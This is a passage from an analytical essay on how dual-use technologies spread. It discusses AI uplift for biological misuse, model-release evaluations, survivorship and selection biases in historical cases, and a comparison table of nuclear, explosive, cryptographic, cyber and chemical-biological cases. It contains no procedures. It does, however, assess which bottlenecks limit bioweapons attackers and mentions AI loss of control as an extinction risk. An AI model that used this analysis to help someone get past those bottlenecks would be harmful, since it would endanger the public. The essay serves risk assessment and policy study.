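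*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues at SecureBio, goes further, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak basis for security. This conflicts with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history, though perhaps less than the title implies. She mostly studied large programmes trying to produce reliable weapons in quantity, and someone who wants to start an outbreak with an agent that spreads by itself may need much less. The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the novices without AI mastered one basic task that people had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence.

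Organised groups, insiders and trained scientists may also be a greater concern than novices. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to remain limited by physical work, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and turn better information into action. Insiders can bypass many controls. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. They do not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, because legitimate research can look much the same. But the users were trained scientists, and Anthropic could cut them off only because it hosted the model.

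Developers of new models often measure only how much a release would add to what people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says the results are not statistically significant. This comparison makes sense for a single release decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is available, but it can hide a trend. If each new model helps an attacker 20% more than the one before, every release looks like a small step, but after five releases the help is about two and a half times what it was.

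Better evidence will be hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that realistic studies of weapons development could break national security laws or treaties, and that much of the relevant data is classified. So researchers test harmless substitutes and have to guess how well the results carry over. On present evidence, AI greatly reduces the shortage of knowledge and modestly reduces the shortage of practical skill. Nobody has yet measured how much the best models of late 2026 help a trained group, the case that matters most for catastrophic risk.

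### Famous cases and survivors

Five cases are too few to support a general law. Even if one in five powerful technologies led to a catastrophe when it spread, there would be a 33% chance that a sample of five would include no catastrophes. The cases are also not fully independent, since the same few governments appear in most of them and ransomware combines two of the technologies.

The usual examples of dual-use technologies are famous, which makes them a poor sample. If 100 technologies spread widely and five do serious harm, historians will probably write about all five. If they also write about five of the 95 harmless ones, half of their cases will be harmful, compared with 5% of all 100. Cronin says the cases in her book are not a random sample. She chose dynamite and the Kalashnikov for their outsized effect on political violence, though she also examined why rival explosives such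 as guncotton failed to catch on. Secrecy can bias the record the other way, because governments seldom publicise the plots they stop or the weapons programmes they run.

Failed predictions of disaster also deserve some weight. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on those predictions after roughly 25 years without such an event. Anyone who now predicts a catastrophe from open models should explain why their forecast is better than those were. However, Danzig and his colleagues thought the years without such an event gave limited comfort. They compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty but some are loaded (CNAS quotes the passage in its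 announcement of their report).

The hardest bias to correct is that only survivors can look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this the "anthropic shadow". Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that anyone is left to study it afterwards. Among the histories in which someone is looking back, the share that contain the catastrophe is

PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

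If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is only 9%. About nine in ten groups of surviving historians would find a peaceful record, even though the danger was 50%. If Q is 80%, the share is 44%, close to the true 50%, so the record is almost accurate.

The correction is therefore large only for disasters that would leave almost nobody to study them. It hardly affects the evidence on dynamite, encryption or WannaCry. It matters somewhat for nuclear weapons, depending on how many people would survive a nuclear war, and it matters most for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI that killed nearly everyone. Near misses help somewhat because they leave witnesses even when the disaster itself would not. The false alarms Sagan documented are therefore more informative about nuclear risk than the 81 years without a nuclear war.

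### Benign and harmful diffusion

In these cases, how much harm one user could do mattered more than how many users there were. Strong encryption reached billions of people with mostly good results, while two governments carried out the two worst attacks with the stolen cyber tools. Dynamite and rifles spread widely without threatening the survival of a country's whole population, because each extra victim required more explosive, more ammunition or more attackers. WannaCry and NotPetya spread by themselves, as a contagious disease does, so the damage no longer depended on the attackers' effort.

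For technologies whose worst use could be catastrophic, safety came from a physical or practical bottleneck. Nuclear materials are scarce and hard to hide, and skill with living organisms takes years to acquire. Treaties and police work helped because these bottlenecks gave officials time to act and something to watch, so anything that removes a bottleneck also makes those safeguards less effective.

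Wide distribution helped defenders when people could easily protect themselves without waiting for others, as with encryption. It helped much less when a fix already existed but had to reach every machine in a network, as in 2017 and again with the PHP flaws of 2026. A general-purpose AI model can assist with all of these activities, so distributing it widely may be harmless in one field and harmful in another.

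| Case | Who gained the capability, and how fast | Limit on one actor's harm | Rule for defence | What happened | Condition that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states in about eighty years | Almost none, apart from fear of retaliation | Weakest link for securing materials | No use in war since 1945, with several near misses | Scarce materials that inspectors could monitor |
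| Dynamite and the assault rifle | Millions of people within decades | Amount of explosive or ammunition, and number of attackers | Mostly total effort | Many attacks and a large total toll, but limited harm per attack | Harm grew only with the attacker's own effort |
| Public cryptography | A few experts in the 1970s, billions of users by the 2010s | Hides crimes and locks files, but does no physical damage | Best shot for design, then each user's own choice | Stronger security overall, some lost wiretaps, and ransomware | Protection was cheap and did not depend on others |
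| Stolen cyber tools | Anyone online, within a day | Little, once a program spread by itself | Weakest link within a network | WannaCry and NotPetya within 11 weeks, with damage in the billions of dollars | The fix existed but had not reached everyone |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very few non-state groups | Skill and organisation | Weakest link for securing dangerous materials | 20 deaths from Aum's sarin and none known from its biological attacks | Tacit knowledge, which AI may be eroding |
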